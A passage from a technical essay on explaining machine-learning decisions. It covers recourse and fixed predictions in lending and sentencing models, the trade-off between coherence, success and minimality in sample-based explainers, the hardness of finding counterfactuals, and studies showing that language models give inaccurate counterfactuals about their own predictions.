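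However, an accurate report about the model doesn't justify the model. Of the 42 people refused in the example with repeat applicants, 15 would have repaid, and they can do nothing to show it. The lender won't discover its mistake either, because it only learns whether people repay if it approves them. Kothari and colleagues argue that in lending and hiring, a model should respond to at least some of what people do, even if this has drawbacks, because access to credit and jobs is a matter of equal opportunity.

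Giving more people recourse may barely reduce a model's accuracy. Ustun and colleagues trained nine credit models on data from 30,000 people, changing only a setting that affects how many features the model uses. Test error hardly changed. The models that used the most features gave everyone recourse, but fewer people had recourse as the number of features fell, because the models dropped features that people could change. They traced the problem to a fixed feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan. They suggested replacing it with one that records whether the person has defaulted recently, which people can change by paying on time and waiting.

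Kothari and colleagues recommend comparing models that are about equally accurate and choosing the one with the fewest fixed predictions. On heloc this meant choosing their XGBoost model, with 22.3% fixed predictions, over the random forest, with 31.3%. Among the models that Cheon and colleagues trained, it would mean choosing the random forest, with 31.3%, over XGBoost, with 53.1%. A lender therefore has to test the model it intends to use and can't rely on published results for that type of model.

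The usual objection to blocking a model because of fixed predictions is that the limits on what people can change may be wrong. In the german dataset, for example, Kothari and colleagues treat the amount and length of the loan as fixed, although an applicant could ask to borrow less or repay sooner. Ustun and colleagues let both change in the same dataset, and one of their suggested changes reduces a loan from $7,432 to $3,684 and its length from 36 months to 25. Some of the fixed predictions that Kothari and colleagues found in this dataset might disappear if both could change. In the heloc dataset, Kothari and colleagues also treat an outside estimate of an applicant's credit risk as fixed, even though it might improve if the applicant paid off some debts.

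Kothari and colleagues suggest handling such disagreements by running the test with only the limits everyone accepts. Removing a limit never shrinks the reachable set, so a prediction that is fixed under the agreed limits is also fixed under anyone's stricter ones. A prediction that can change under the agreed limits may still be fixed for a person who faces obstacles those limits leave out. They therefore recommend using the test to find models that do harm, but not to certify that a model is safe.

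A model can also avoid fixed predictions without helping anyone much. Ustun and colleagues mention a model that gives someone recourse only if her income rises from $50,000 to $1 million. In one of their experiments, they trained a credit model on the givemecredit dataset, leaving out everyone under 35. To be approved, the typical young adult had to move at least one feature by 66 percentiles, compared with 14 for a model trained on everyone. A person may also be able to get approval in a way that has little to do with repaying a loan. Cheon and colleagues describe a refused applicant who could get credit by taking out multiple credit lines. A rule that blocked every model with a fixed prediction would still allow all of these cases.

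Cheon and colleagues make the milder proposal of notifying developers or regulators when a prediction is fixed. Someone could then check which of the person's fixed values guarantee the outcome. The person may be able to change some of these values later, for example by retaking a failed exam next year, but not others, such as her age.

The case for blocking a model is strongest when the prediction stays fixed under very loose limits. Lawless and colleagues tested a tool that Pennsylvania developed to inform criminal sentences. It scores the risk of reoffending from 37 features and counts a score under 5 as low risk. They held only age and gender fixed and let everything else change, including a person's whole criminal record, as long as the result was logically consistent. They still found two groups that the tool can never rate as low risk, including men aged 21 to 25. Ustun and colleagues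 had argued in 2018 that people should be able to change such a prediction by clearing their criminal record, since otherwise the model would be judging some of them on age alone. The limits in this test were looser than in real life, because real people can't erase their records at will. Defending the tool therefore requires arguing that age and gender are enough to rule out a low-risk rating.

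## What success costs when explanations must be consistent

Every decision has a sufficient reason, but to verify one an explainer may have to check every possible instance. Sixteen yes-or-no features give 65,536 instances, and forty give about a trillion. An explainer often has to treat a large neural network as a black box, so it can submit instances and see the output but can't inspect how the network works. Many explainers therefore work from a sample of instances, such as the training data. They accept a reason if no sampled instance containing it has a different class.

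Deletion is fast on a sample, taking time proportional to mn² to find a minimal reason from m instances with n features. Amgoud and colleagues add that using a sample suits machine learning, because developers also train models on a dataset rather than on every possible instance. LIME and Anchors, two well-known explanation tools, use samples of instances close to the one they explain.

The drawback is that a reason can fit the whole sample and fail outside it, and nobody can tell this from the reason alone. But sometimes an explainer gives two reasons, for different classes, that can't both be true. Anyone can see this conflict by comparing the reasons, without running the model.

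### The antelope and the crow

Amgoud and colleagues give an example from the zoo dataset, which describes 101 animals by 16 features and sorts them into seven classes. They assume a classifier that classifies all 101 correctly. One minimal reason for classifying the antelope as a mammal is {milk=1}, since every animal in the dataset that gives milk is a mammal. For the crow, {feathers=1} is a minimal reason, since every animal in the dataset with feathers is a bird. But the feature space also contains animals with both milk and feathers. The classifier must give such an animal a single class, so at least one of the two reasons implies a class that the classifier doesn't assign.

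Coherence forbids such pairs. Written out, it requires that

if κ(x) ≠ κ(x′), then E ∪ E′ is inconsistent for every E ∈ L(x) and E′ ∈ L(x′),

where "inconsistent" means that some feature has one value in E and another in E′. Sufficient reasons that hold over the full feature space always satisfy this, because an instance that contained two of them for different classes would have to belong to both classes.

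No animal both has feathers and gives milk. If the explainer knew this as a constraint, the conflict would disappear, and Amgoud and colleagues suggest constraints as a possible solution to such conflicts. But a combination of features can be missing from a sample and still be possible. In *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023) give the example of a bank that approves one customer because he is 45 or younger and refuses another because she earns 50K or less. A 30-year-old who earns 40K fits both explanations, so if both were true, the bank would have to approve and refuse him.

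Coherence does not guarantee truth, although Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier describe the explanations that satisfy it as correct. A conflict proves that at least one reason is false, but reasons that don't conflict can all be false. This happens with the earlier classifier, which outputs 1 exactly when its two features differ. If the sample contains only (0,0) and (0,1), the reasons {f₂=0} for class 0 and {f₂=1} for class 1 are coherent because no instance satisfies both. But both are false, since (1,0) is in class 1 and (1,1) is in class 0.

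### Four properties that conflict

Amgoud and colleagues prove that no explainer can satisfy success, containment, coherence and sample-based minimality together. Sample-based minimality means that dropping any literal from a reason leaves a set that fits an instance of another class in the sample. Their counterexample has two features, three classes and a sample of three instances:

| Instance | f₁ | f₂ | Class |
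|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If an explainer has all four properties, its explanations must be valid on the sample. Otherwise, an explanation could also fit a sampled instance of another class, and it would then conflict with that instance's own explanation.

Containment limits an explanation of x₁ to ∅, {f₁=0}, {f₂=1} or the whole instance. The empty set fits every instance, and {f₁=0} also fits x₃, so neither is valid. The whole instance is valid but not minimal, because {f₂=1} alone also fits nothing else in the sample, so {f₂=1} is the only possible explanation. The same steps leave only {f₁=1} for x₂. Success requires the explainer to return both explanations, but the instance (1,1) contains both, so coherence fails.

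The theorem shows that the four properties cannot all hold for some samples, though they may for others. Without x₃, the explainer could give {f₁=0} for x₁ and {f₁=1} for x₂, which are coherent.

Two classes are enough for the conflict, as the college shows. Applicant D has the same record as Greg except that D failed the exam. Suppose the sample consists of Susan, Greg, B and D:

| Applicant | E | F | W | GPA | Decision | Minimal reasons on this sample |
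|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Admit | {GPA=1} |
| Greg | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Admit | {E=1, F=0}, {E=1, W=1} |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Deny | {F=1, GPA=0}, {W=0, GPA=0} |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Deny | {E=0} |

Susan differs from B only in her grades, so every reason for her admission must contain GPA=1, and in this sample that literal alone is enough. D differs from Greg only in the exam, so every reason for D's denial must contain E=0, which is also enough alone. An applicant who failed the exam but has good grades satisfies both reasons. The college denies such applicants, so Susan's reason is false.

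A sufficient reason has to be part of the instance, so containment must stay. An explainer can therefore give up coherence, success or minimality.

### Giving up coherence

The simplest explainer returns every minimal reason on the sample, even though some will contradict others. It always returns an explanation, and its explanations are short.

Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier measured how often such reasons conflict. For five datasets, two of them shortened, they built the whole feature space, drew random samples of different sizes and counted the minimal reasons that conflicted with no other. When the sample contained half of all possible instances, between 0.04% and 3.48% of the reasons were free of conflict, depending on the dataset. The range rose to 16% to 42% with seven-eighths of the instances, and to 39% to 67% with fifteen-sixteenths. A real training set contains a far smaller share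 of the feature space than any of these samples. But they note that real instances may occupy only a small part of that space, in which case many of the conflicts would concern instances that never occur.

They treat these percentages as the share of correct reasons, which isn't quite right. In the college sample, each of the six minimal reasons conflicts with another, but three are true: {E=1, F=0}, {E=1, W=1} and {E=0}. A true reason counts as conflicting whenever a false one is compatible with it.

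An auditor with access to the model can also use a conflict by submitting an instance that fits both reasons and seeing which class it gets. One query about an applicant with good grades and a failed exam would show that {GPA=1} doesn't guarantee admission.

### Giving up success

Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier instead remove conflicting reasons, using methods from argumentation theory, which studies how to decide what to accept when arguments conflict. Their explainers work in four steps:

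1. Pair every minimal reason on the sample with its class. Each pair is an argument.
2. Let two arguments attack each other if their classes differ but some instance could contain both reasons.
3. Find the stable extensions. These are sets of arguments that don't attack one another and that between them attack every argument outside the set.
4. Select some or all of the stable extensions and keep only the arguments that appear in every one selected.

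The college sample has three pairs of attacking arguments:

| Reason for admission | Reason for denial | An instance that fits both |
|---|---|---|
| {GPA=1} | {E=0} | Good grades, failed exam |
| {E=1, F=0} | {W=0, GPA=0} | Passed exam, applied before, no work experience, poor grades |
| {E=1, W=1} | {F=1, GPA=0} | Passed exam, first application, work experience, poor grades |

Each stable extension contains one reason from each of the three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 extensions. No reason appears in all of them, so an explainer that selects every extension returns ∅ for all four applicants. Each pair has one true reason and one false one, and the explainer discards both because nothing in the sample distinguishes them.

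Other versions select fewer extensions in the hope of keeping more reasons. One selects the extensions with the most arguments, and another selects those whose reasons cover the most instances. Neither helps with the college sample, where the selected extensions still have no reason in common. They did better on the real datasets. The table gives the percentage of instances for which each explainer returned nothing, calculated from the shares that the researchers report as explained:

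| Dataset | All extensions | Extensions with most arguments | Extensions covering most instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 100% | 60% | 86% |
| diabetes | 100% | 40% | 64% |
| titanic | 100% | 57% | 19% |
| recidivism | 100% | 52% | 4% |
| lending | 100% | 52% | 58% |

A fourth version, which selects the extensions that explain the most classes, also returned no explanations for anyone. The researchers attribute this to the datasets having only two classes.

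Selecting for coverage left more people without an explanation on three of the datasets. This can happen because the selection counts how many instances each extension covers by itself, but the explainer keeps only the arguments that all the selected extensions share. In a small example in the same paper, three extensions tie for the widest coverage, each covering six of the seven instances, but the one argument they share explains only two.

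Recidivism was the only dataset on which an explainer came close to success, and that explainer gave no explanation for 86% of people in the adult dataset. A lender that had to give every refused customer a reason could not use any of these methods alone.

### Giving up minimality

Amgoud and colleagues introduced the first sample-based explainers with both success and coherence. They call them coherent explainers and define them through envelopes. An envelope is a set of reasons with three properties:

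- The set is coherent, so no instance can contain two of its reasons for different classes.
- Every reason in it is valid on the sample for some instance.
- Every instance in the sample contains at least one of its reasons.

A coherent explainer uses one envelope for the whole sample and, for each question, returns the reasons in the envelope that are part of the instance. Success follows from the third property and coherence from the first. Amgoud and colleagues also prove the converse, that every explainer with success, containment and coherence works this way.

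An envelope always exists, because the sample itself is one. Any two different instances disagree on at least one feature, so no instance can contain both. The explainer that uses this envelope is the trivial explainer, which always returns the whole instance.

### The irrefutable explainer

A less trivial choice is the irrefutable explainer. It considers every reason that is valid on the sample, minimal or not, and keeps those that conflict with no valid reason for another class. The whole instance always survives, so the explainer always has an answer. It usually returns several reasons, so the table below shows only its shortest reason for each applicant in the college sample, next to the minimal reasons that hold for all sixteen possible instances:

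| Applicant | Minimal on the sample | Shortest irrefutable reason | Minimal over all instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan | {GPA=1} | {E=1, GPA=1} | {E=1, GPA=1} |
| Greg | {E=1, F=0}, {E=1, W=1} | {E=1, F=0, W=1} | {E=1, F=0}, {E=1, W=1} |
| B | {F=1, GPA=0}, {W=0, GPA=0} | {F=1, W=0, GPA=0} | {F=1, W=0, GPA=0} |
| D | {E=0} | {E=0, GPA=0} | {E=0} |

For Susan and B, the literal that looks unnecessary on the sample makes the reason true, so giving up sample-based minimality does them no harm. Greg and D each get a literal they don't need. D's extra literal only serves to contradict Susan's false reason, {GPA=1}, and D might conclude from it that better grades would have helped.

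All four irrefutable reasons happen to be true of the college, but the method does not guarantee that an irrefutable reason is true. For the classifier that outputs 1 when its features differ, {f₂=0} is irrefutable on the two-instance sample but false.

With more features, these reasons can become very long. For the antelope, Amgoud and colleagues found an irrefutable reason that uses 14 of the 16 features, including that the antelope has no feathers, is not venomous and has a tail. If any of the 14 were removed, the reason would conflict with a valid reason for some animal of another class. For instance, the literal feathers=0 is needed to contradict the crow's {feathers=1}. Amgoud and colleagues admit that users learn little from a reason this long.

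The explainer can at least find such a reason quickly. To check a candidate reason E, it takes each sample instance of another class and removes the literals that contradict E. If the remaining literals are a valid reason for that instance, E has a conflict. If they are not, no subset of them is valid either, so one test per instance is enough. The whole check takes time at most proportional to n²m².

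The explainer's answers can change as the sample grows, even when the new data doesn't contradict them. Suppose the sample contains (0,0) with class 0 and (1,0) with class 1. Then {f₁=0} is an irrefutable reason for class 0. If someone adds (1,1) with class 1, {f₂=1} becomes a valid reason for class 1. Since (0,1) would contain both {f₁=0} and {f₂=1}, the explainer no longer gives {f₁=0} as a reason, although every instance in the sample still fits it. A bank using this method could give a customer a reason in May and withdraw it in June.

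### The surrogate decision tree

A surrogate explainer trains a second, simpler classifier that agrees with the original on the whole sample, then explains that classifier over the full feature space. The explanations are coherent because the second classifier gives each instance only one class. A decision tree can always serve as the second classifier, since it can keep splitting the sample until each part contains a single class.

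Amgoud and colleagues trained a tree on the zoo dataset with the classic ID3 algorithm. The tree tests milk first because it separates all the mammals from the other animals. The antelope's reason is then {milk=1}, which has one literal, whereas the irrefutable reason had 14. The crow's reason is {milk=0, feathers=1}. The sample requires only feathers=1, but adding milk=0 prevents a contradiction with the antelope's reason.

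This looks like the best of the three coherent explainers, but the reasons describe the tree, which may differ from the original classifier outside the sample. The reasons also depend on which tree the algorithm builds. A tree that tested feathers first and then milk could fit all 101 animals equally well. It would give the crow {feathers=1} and the antelope {feathers=0, milk=1}. The two trees disagree about an animal with both feathers and milk, and the dataset contains no such animal. Amgoud and colleagues call the choice of surrogate essentially arbitrary.

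Every coherent explainer has a version of this problem. Amgoud and colleagues prove that, for any envelope, some classifier agrees with the original on the sample and satisfies every reason in the envelope over the full feature space. A coherent set of explanations is therefore always accurate for some possible classifier, but that classifier need not be the one that made the decision.

They recommend keeping success, because legislators want people to have a right to an explanation, and keeping coherence, because explanations should not be wrong. The argument for coherence is weaker than it looks, because an explainer can remove a contradiction without removing the error behind it, as a surrogate does when it classifies the feathered animal without consulting the original classifier. An auditor who saw {milk=1} and {feathers=1} would know that something was wrong and which instance to test,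 but she would see no sign of a problem in the tree's explanations. Coherence is more valuable when the organisation intends to apply its explanations as rules in future cases, since it can't follow two rules that contradict each other.

### When several models disagree

A similar problem arises when one organisation has several models. Neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points are often equally accurate overall but disagree about individual people. Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2023), in *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling (Technical Report)*, give the example of an unemployed 33-year-old with a low credit rating who applies for a loan. Two of the bank's three models reject her, so the bank rejects her by majority vote. A change that is enough for one model to accept her may not be enough for the other two.

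Jiang and colleagues assume that the bank has already computed one counterfactual for each model. They call the most basic requirement non-emptiness, which means that the answer must contain at least one model and at least one counterfactual. It corresponds to success. In their main example there are five models, three of which reject the applicant. The counterfactuals c₁, c₂ and c₃ belong to M₁, M₂ and M₃, and the three models respond to them as follows:

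| Counterfactual | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| c₂ | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| c₃ | Accept | Reject | Accept |

If the bank gives her only counterfactuals that work for all three models, it can't give her any, which violates non-emptiness. If it gives her all three counterfactuals, each will fail on one of the models.

The method considers only three candidates, so an empty answer here doesn't prove that no change would satisfy all three models. If all three accept some instance, she could in principle change her features to match it, though it may be much further away than c₁, c₂ or c₃. The requirement is also stricter than the vote, which she lost by three to two. One more acceptance would be enough to win, provided that the two models that accepted her still do. Agreement among all three matters more if the bank might later replace the vote with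 a single model.

Jiang and colleagues propose argumentative ensembling, which treats models and counterfactuals as arguments. Two models attack each other if they make different decisions about the applicant. A model and a counterfactual attack each other if the counterfactual doesn't change the model's decision. Each model and its counterfactual support each other. If the bank ranks the models, for instance by accuracy, an attack from a lower-ranked model on a higher-ranked one doesn't count. The method returns the largest group of models and counterfactuals that is free of conflict and can defend itself against attacks from outside. It always returns at least one model with its counterfactual, because a top-ranked model and its counterfactual can defend themselves against any attack.

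The method abandons majority voting to achieve this. In *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025) rank the five models by accuracy and then by simplicity. The largest acceptable group consists of M₄, M₅ and their counterfactuals, so the bank now accepts the applicant whom the majority rejected. If the models were ranked equally, M₁, M₃ and their counterfactuals would form a group of the same size. The method breaks ties at random, so whether she got the loan would depend on chance.

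This conflict is avoidable, unlike the one between success, coherence and sample-based minimality. M₁ and M₃ both belong to the majority, and c₁ and c₃ each work for both models. A bank could keep the rejection and return c₁ and c₃, which would satisfy all six properties that Jiang and colleagues list. These properties require a counterfactual to work only for the models in the answer, so a single majority model with its own counterfactual would satisfy all of them except the one that requires more than one model. The applicant would need to know which models the answer covers, because M₂ would still reject her if she followed either c₁ or c₃.

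Jiang and colleagues report that argumentative ensembling always provided valid counterfactuals in their 2023 experiments, with little effect on accuracy. The 2025 paper extends the method to four rules for deciding which groups are acceptable and tests it on three datasets. The rules reduce to two because they form two equivalent pairs. The stricter rule guarantees non-emptiness, but the looser one can return counterfactuals without any supporting model. Jiang and colleagues found that this almost never happened in practice.

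## What an empty answer means and what to return instead

An explainer can return ∅ for any of three causes, which look the same to the person who asked:

- Non-existence: there is no explanation of the requested type. B has no sceptical counterfactual, for example, and an applicant with a fixed prediction has no feasible one.
- A missed explanation: one exists, but the search did not find it, perhaps because it ran out of time.
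- Withholding: the explainer found at least one explanation and discarded it as unreliable, as the argumentation-based explainers do with conflicting reasons.

An empty answer reflects a fact about the model, or about the model together with the limits on what a person can change, only when no explanation exists. An explainer that doesn't report why its answer is empty can mislead people. Someone who could be admitted with better grades may give up because a search timed out, and someone whose prediction is fixed may spend a year improving grades that make no difference.

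Amgoud and Cooper define the task of finding an explanation more strictly. A program must return an explanation if one exists and "none" otherwise. A program that returns "none" whenever it runs out of time does not solve this task.

### Existing and being findable

An explanation that must exist can still be hard to find. Computer scientists often measure such difficulty against SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a Boolean formula true. A SAT solver is a program that finds such a choice or proves that none exists. Solvers are fast on many large formulas, but no known method is fast on all of them. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for SAT.

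Suppose the classifier is a known Boolean formula, like the college's. Cooper and Amgoud note that a sufficient reason is then easy to find if its length doesn't matter, because the whole instance is one. Finding a minimal sufficient reason takes a polynomial number of solver calls, and the deletion procedure needs one per literal. To test whether it can drop A's exam result, E=0, the procedure uses the solver to check whether the college admits anyone with F=1, W=0 and GPA=0. The solver finds nobody, so the procedure drops E=0.

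An ordinary counterfactual also always exists, but Amgoud and Cooper prove that finding one is NP-hard. Their proof turns any formula into a classifier. For example, a college might have a long list of requirements, such as "a science subject or a language" and "no resits or a reference", and admit only applicants who meet all of them and have paid a deposit. It refuses an applicant with none of these features because she hasn't paid the deposit. Any counterfactual for her must include the deposit and a combination of features that meets all the requirements at once, and finding that combination amounts to solving SAT.

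The proof has a small gap. If the requirements contradict one another, the college admits nobody, so the classifier uses only one class, which Amgoud and Cooper's definitions exclude. The conclusion still holds. Suppose a method always found a counterfactual within a known polynomial time whenever one existed. Someone could run it for that long and check whether the college's rule admits the applicant it outputs. The requirements are compatible exactly when it does. The method would then solve SAT, so knowing that a counterfactual exists doesn't make it easy to find.

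The table compares several types of explanation for a classifier with n yes-or-no features.

| Explanation | Always exists? | Finding one | Checking a proposed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason of any length | Yes | Return the whole instance | co-NP-complete |
| Minimal sufficient reason | Yes | At most n solver calls | At most n + 1 solver calls |
| Ordinary counterfactual | Yes | NP-hard, but one solver call is enough | One run of the classifier |
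| Counterfactual with the fewest changes | Yes | NP-hard | co-NP-complete |
| Sceptical counterfactual | No | One run of the classifier | co-NP-complete |

In a co-NP-complete check, a single counterexample refutes a claim, but confirming the claim means ruling out every possible counterexample. For example, one instance that contains a proposed sufficient reason but has a different class is enough to refute that reason.

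Sceptical counterfactuals may not exist, but they are the easiest counterfactuals to search for when features are binary, because the explainer only has to reverse every feature and run the classifier once. The search is NP-hard when features have three or more values.

A lender that has approved even one customer under its current model already has a counterfactual for every refused applicant: the approved customer's values on the features where the two differ. The hardness result for ordinary counterfactuals therefore matters less to such a lender. Finding a good counterfactual is still hard. Amgoud and Cooper adjust their classifier so that changing every feature always works, and show that it is still co-NP-complete to confirm that no counterfactual needs fewer changes.

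They also claim that one solver call is enough to find a counterfactual with a minimal set of changed features, but their proof checks only that the class changes. For A, {E=1, F=0, W=1} passes that check but is not minimal, because {E=1, W=1} also works. An explainer can find a minimal one with n calls. It goes through the features in turn and checks whether a counterfactual still exists when that feature and those it has already fixed keep their present values.

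Removing superfluous reasons takes more computation under constraints. Cooper and Amgoud's coverage filter makes up to n calls to a procedure for a class of problems thought to be harder than SAT, plus up to 2n solver calls if the reason must also be minimal. On a sample of m instances, the filter takes time at most proportional to m²n², but the explanations may be false outside the sample.

### How to prove that there is none

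A SAT solver can prove non-existence as well as find explanations. Suppose A cannot retake the exam. The explainer adds this limit to the formula for admission and gives the solver

E ∧ (¬F ∨ W ∨ GPA) ∧ ¬E.

No values make this true, so A has no feasible counterfactual. Many solvers can also output which of the fixed values made the formula impossible, here E=0, and those values are a sufficient reason for the refusal. If the solver runs out of time, we still don't know whether a feasible counterfactual exists.

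Some classifiers don't need a solver. Amgoud and Cooper mention that certain questions take only polynomial time for decision trees and monotonic functions. The college's rule is monotonic, since passing the exam, work experience, good grades and an earlier application can only help. To test whether A has a feasible counterfactual, the explainer can leave the exam as it is, set the other three features to their best values, and run the classifier once. The result is applicant C, whom the college denies, so no smaller improvement could work either. This shortcut works only if the person can change the three features independently.

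If a model has no manageable formula, an explainer can check every instance the person can reach, as Kothari and colleagues do. It needs the complete list of these instances only if a partial list contains no counterfactual. The lists depend only on what people can change, so a lender can reuse them to compare any number of models.

### How often practical methods fail

In *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, Guidotti (2022) reviewed and tested the counterfactual explainers available at the time. He concluded that none could guarantee all the properties he considered, which included minimality, actionability and stability.

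Most current methods that explain individual decisions return changes that work. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, and most of those that explain one decision at a time reached perfect validity. Methods that look for advice to fit many people had more trouble. AReS, which seeks a single fixed change for everyone, had a validity of 0.17 on the adult income data, so its advice worked for about one person in six. GLOBE-CE, which keeps the direction of the change the same for everyone but varies its size, had perfect or near-perfect validity. The failure of AReS is consistent with Amgoud and Cooper's theorem that an explainer can't always give everyone in a class the same advice.

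Furman and colleagues measure validity only among the counterfactuals that a method generates, so a method can have perfect validity and still leave some people without an answer. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, report coverage and base validity separately. Coverage is the share of requests for which a method returns a changed instance, and base validity is the share of those instances to which the current model gives the desired class. They tested eight methods on four datasets, and most scored 100% on both.

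ROAR-LIME, which relies on a linear approximation of the model, answered every request on a wine-quality dataset, but only 72.8% of its answers worked. AP∆S returned nothing for 43 requests (9.6%) on a breast-cancer dataset because each search hit a 30-second time limit. Explanations existed for all 43, since a simple baseline that looks for a similar case in the data returned a valid counterfactual for each one.

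A counterfactual can also work for the record but fail for the person if software has filled in missing values. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) reports 100% counterfactual validity for every method except that of Wachter et al., which reached 84.6%. But recourse validity was lower. With one missing value, methods designed to be robust had a median of 0.856, and every method did worse with three.

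Failures are much more common when the change must be feasible, as Kothari and colleagues found when they tested DiCE on home equity credit.

### The cost of withholding

A lender may retrain its model while an applicant is still working on the change the lender suggested, and the new model may refuse her even after she makes it. Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often counterfactuals still worked across 200 changed versions of each model. An explainer could withhold any counterfactual that seems likely to fail after retraining.

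The results for AP∆S suggest that withholding uncertified counterfactuals can discard many good answers. The method checks whether a counterfactual can be certified against small changes to the model's internal parameters. On the wine data, 78.0% passed, so returning only certified counterfactuals would have left 22% of cases without an answer. Yet the method's counterfactuals on that data, certified or not, still worked for 95.7% of the changed models on average. Even if all the failures had come from the uncertified 22%, those counterfactuals would still have worked about 80% of the time.

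Certified answers may also be bad. On the breast-cancer data, the method returned a certified counterfactual for 85.9% of requests. Its counterfactuals stayed valid after 94% of small parameter changes but only 11% of retrainings from a new random starting point. The certificate doesn't cover retraining, which a borrower is more likely to face.

If a candidate fails its stability test, RobX moves it towards a nearby training case that passes, rather than withholding an answer. Its counterfactuals worked for at least 99.4% of the changed models in every group of tests. The drawback is that the stricter of its two settings always required the largest changes of any method. Many applicants would probably still prefer an answer that requires large changes to no answer, provided they know why the changes are so large.

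### Language models that always answer

If someone asks a language model what would have changed its decision, it nearly always produces an answer, so it comes close to satisfying the success property. However, the answer may be wrong.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on small prediction tasks, such as judging from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. They then asked each model for a counterfactual, an altered version of the case for which the model would have predicted the opposite. The income task has only 1,920 possible cases, so they could run each model on all of them and find the closest counterfactual exactly. They tested each proposed counterfactual in a new conversation, where the model couldn't see its earlier prediction.

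With no further instructions, the models gave valid counterfactuals on the income task 97.14% of the time on average, but the changes were much larger than necessary. When asked to alter a house enough to change its own prediction to a price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. A seller would learn almost nothing from this valid answer about what made the difference, much as with a sufficient reason that lists the whole instance.

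When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, average validity on the income task fell to 36.30%. Across all tasks, the models found a closest counterfactual only 14.9% of the time. Unstable predictions don't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording.

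Larger models may do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to change their own classifications of film reviews and sentence pairs by making small edits to the text. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link with general ability, but their smallest open model had 27 billion parameters, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues tested models as small as one billion.

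Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the evidence for their classification before editing the text. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the passages people had marked as important, but they changed the classification less often. A reader who judged these explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less accurate ones.

The models in both studies came out before 2026, so newer ones may perform differently. In medicine, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports on 900 counterfactuals from six models. All but eight were in a usable format, but only 25.3% were valid. MedGemma, a medical model, reached 61.8% to 68.0% depending on the difficulty of the question, which implies an average of about 17% for the other five. More than half of the invalid answers left the case on the same side of the clinical decision. Another 26% changed the case too much, so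 a valid counterfactual had to do more than change the decision.

These failures are easy to catch when we only need to know whether a change works. Before showing anyone a counterfactual, software can test the altered case on the model in a new conversation. If the prediction stays the same, the software can try again or report that it found nothing. The person may then get no counterfactual, but she won't act on a false one.

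### Choosing a fallback

Whatever the cause of an empty answer, an explainer that looks for counterfactuals can fall back on a sufficient reason, since one always exists. This also suits the legal duties to give reasons, none of which requires a counterfactual. But the person will usually need to know more than that, and what she should hear depends on the cause:

| Cause | What to tell the person | What to add |
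|---|---|---|
| Non-existence | Nothing you can change would alter the decision | The fixed values that guarantee it |
| Missed explanation | We searched and found nothing, but an answer may exist | The most similar recorded case with the desired outcome, with any infeasible step marked |
| Withholding | We found an answer but doubt that it is reliable | That answer and the reason for the doubt, or a more demanding answer that is safer |

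If A cannot retake the exam, the answer is empty because no explanation exists, and the college has four main options. The first is to give A the proof and the sufficient reason behind it, {E=0}. A then knows that better grades or a job would make no difference. This is the most important thing to tell A, but it leaves out what a successful applicant would have needed.

The college could instead give A a closest counterfactual, such as {E=1, GPA=1}, and mark the exam as something A can't change. A can use this to understand and challenge the rule. But A might read it quickly and start working on the grades. The college can't avoid this by choosing another counterfactual, because all of A's counterfactuals include passing the exam.

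It could also relax a limit and search again. Only the limit on the exam is worth relaxing, since failing the exam guarantees denial whatever else changes. The result is useful if A can take next year's exam, or if the college is willing to change its policy on retakes. If the college relaxes the limit without telling A, it gives A advice that A can't follow.

Finally, the college can refer A to a member of staff who can correct the record, allow a retake or overrule the classifier. Someone with none of these powers can only repeat the refusal. Referral is more useful when the search has missed an explanation, because a person who knows the case may think of a change that the search didn't cover.

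For A, the best answer combines the sufficient reason with the counterfactual, stated so that it doesn't sound like advice, and adds a referral. The college could write:

> We have not offered you a place because you did not pass the entrance exam. We refuse everyone who has not passed it. We checked every combination of grades, work experience and application history, and none would have changed our decision. Even with a pass, you would also have needed good grades, work experience or an earlier application. Our rules do not allow you to retake the exam. If you think we have recorded any of these details wrongly, or that we should make an exception, you can contact the admissions office, where staff can correct your record, allow a retake and review the decision.

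The second paragraph matters even though A can't act on it. Suppose A passed the exam but the college recorded the result wrongly. Once the college corrects it, A's record is the same as B's, and the classifier rejects B too. Without that paragraph, A might appeal over the exam alone, win, and then be rejected again.

### Three rates to report

Anyone who publishes results for an explainer should give at least three rates. Coverage is the share of requests that get an explanation. Validity is the share of those explanations that are correct and meet the stated limits. Proven non-existence is the share of requests for which the explainer has proved that no such explanation exists. Together they give the share of requests that the explainer has settled:

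settled = coverage × validity + proven non-existence.

The remaining requests ended in an invalid, missed or withheld explanation. Kostrzewa and Zięba argue for reporting coverage and validity separately, and for adding a combined rate that is the product of coverage, validity and robustness to model changes. They don't need a rate for proven non-existence because they don't test for feasibility, and without feasibility limits a counterfactual always exists.

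Kothari and colleagues' figures for home equity credit show why the third rate is needed. The first row below describes DiCE on their XGBoost model. The second shows what would happen if the lender discarded DiCE's infeasible changes and separately proved which predictions were fixed. The third describes a search that covers every instance each person can reach.

| Explainer | Coverage | Validity | Proven non-existence | Settled |
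|---|---|---|---|---|
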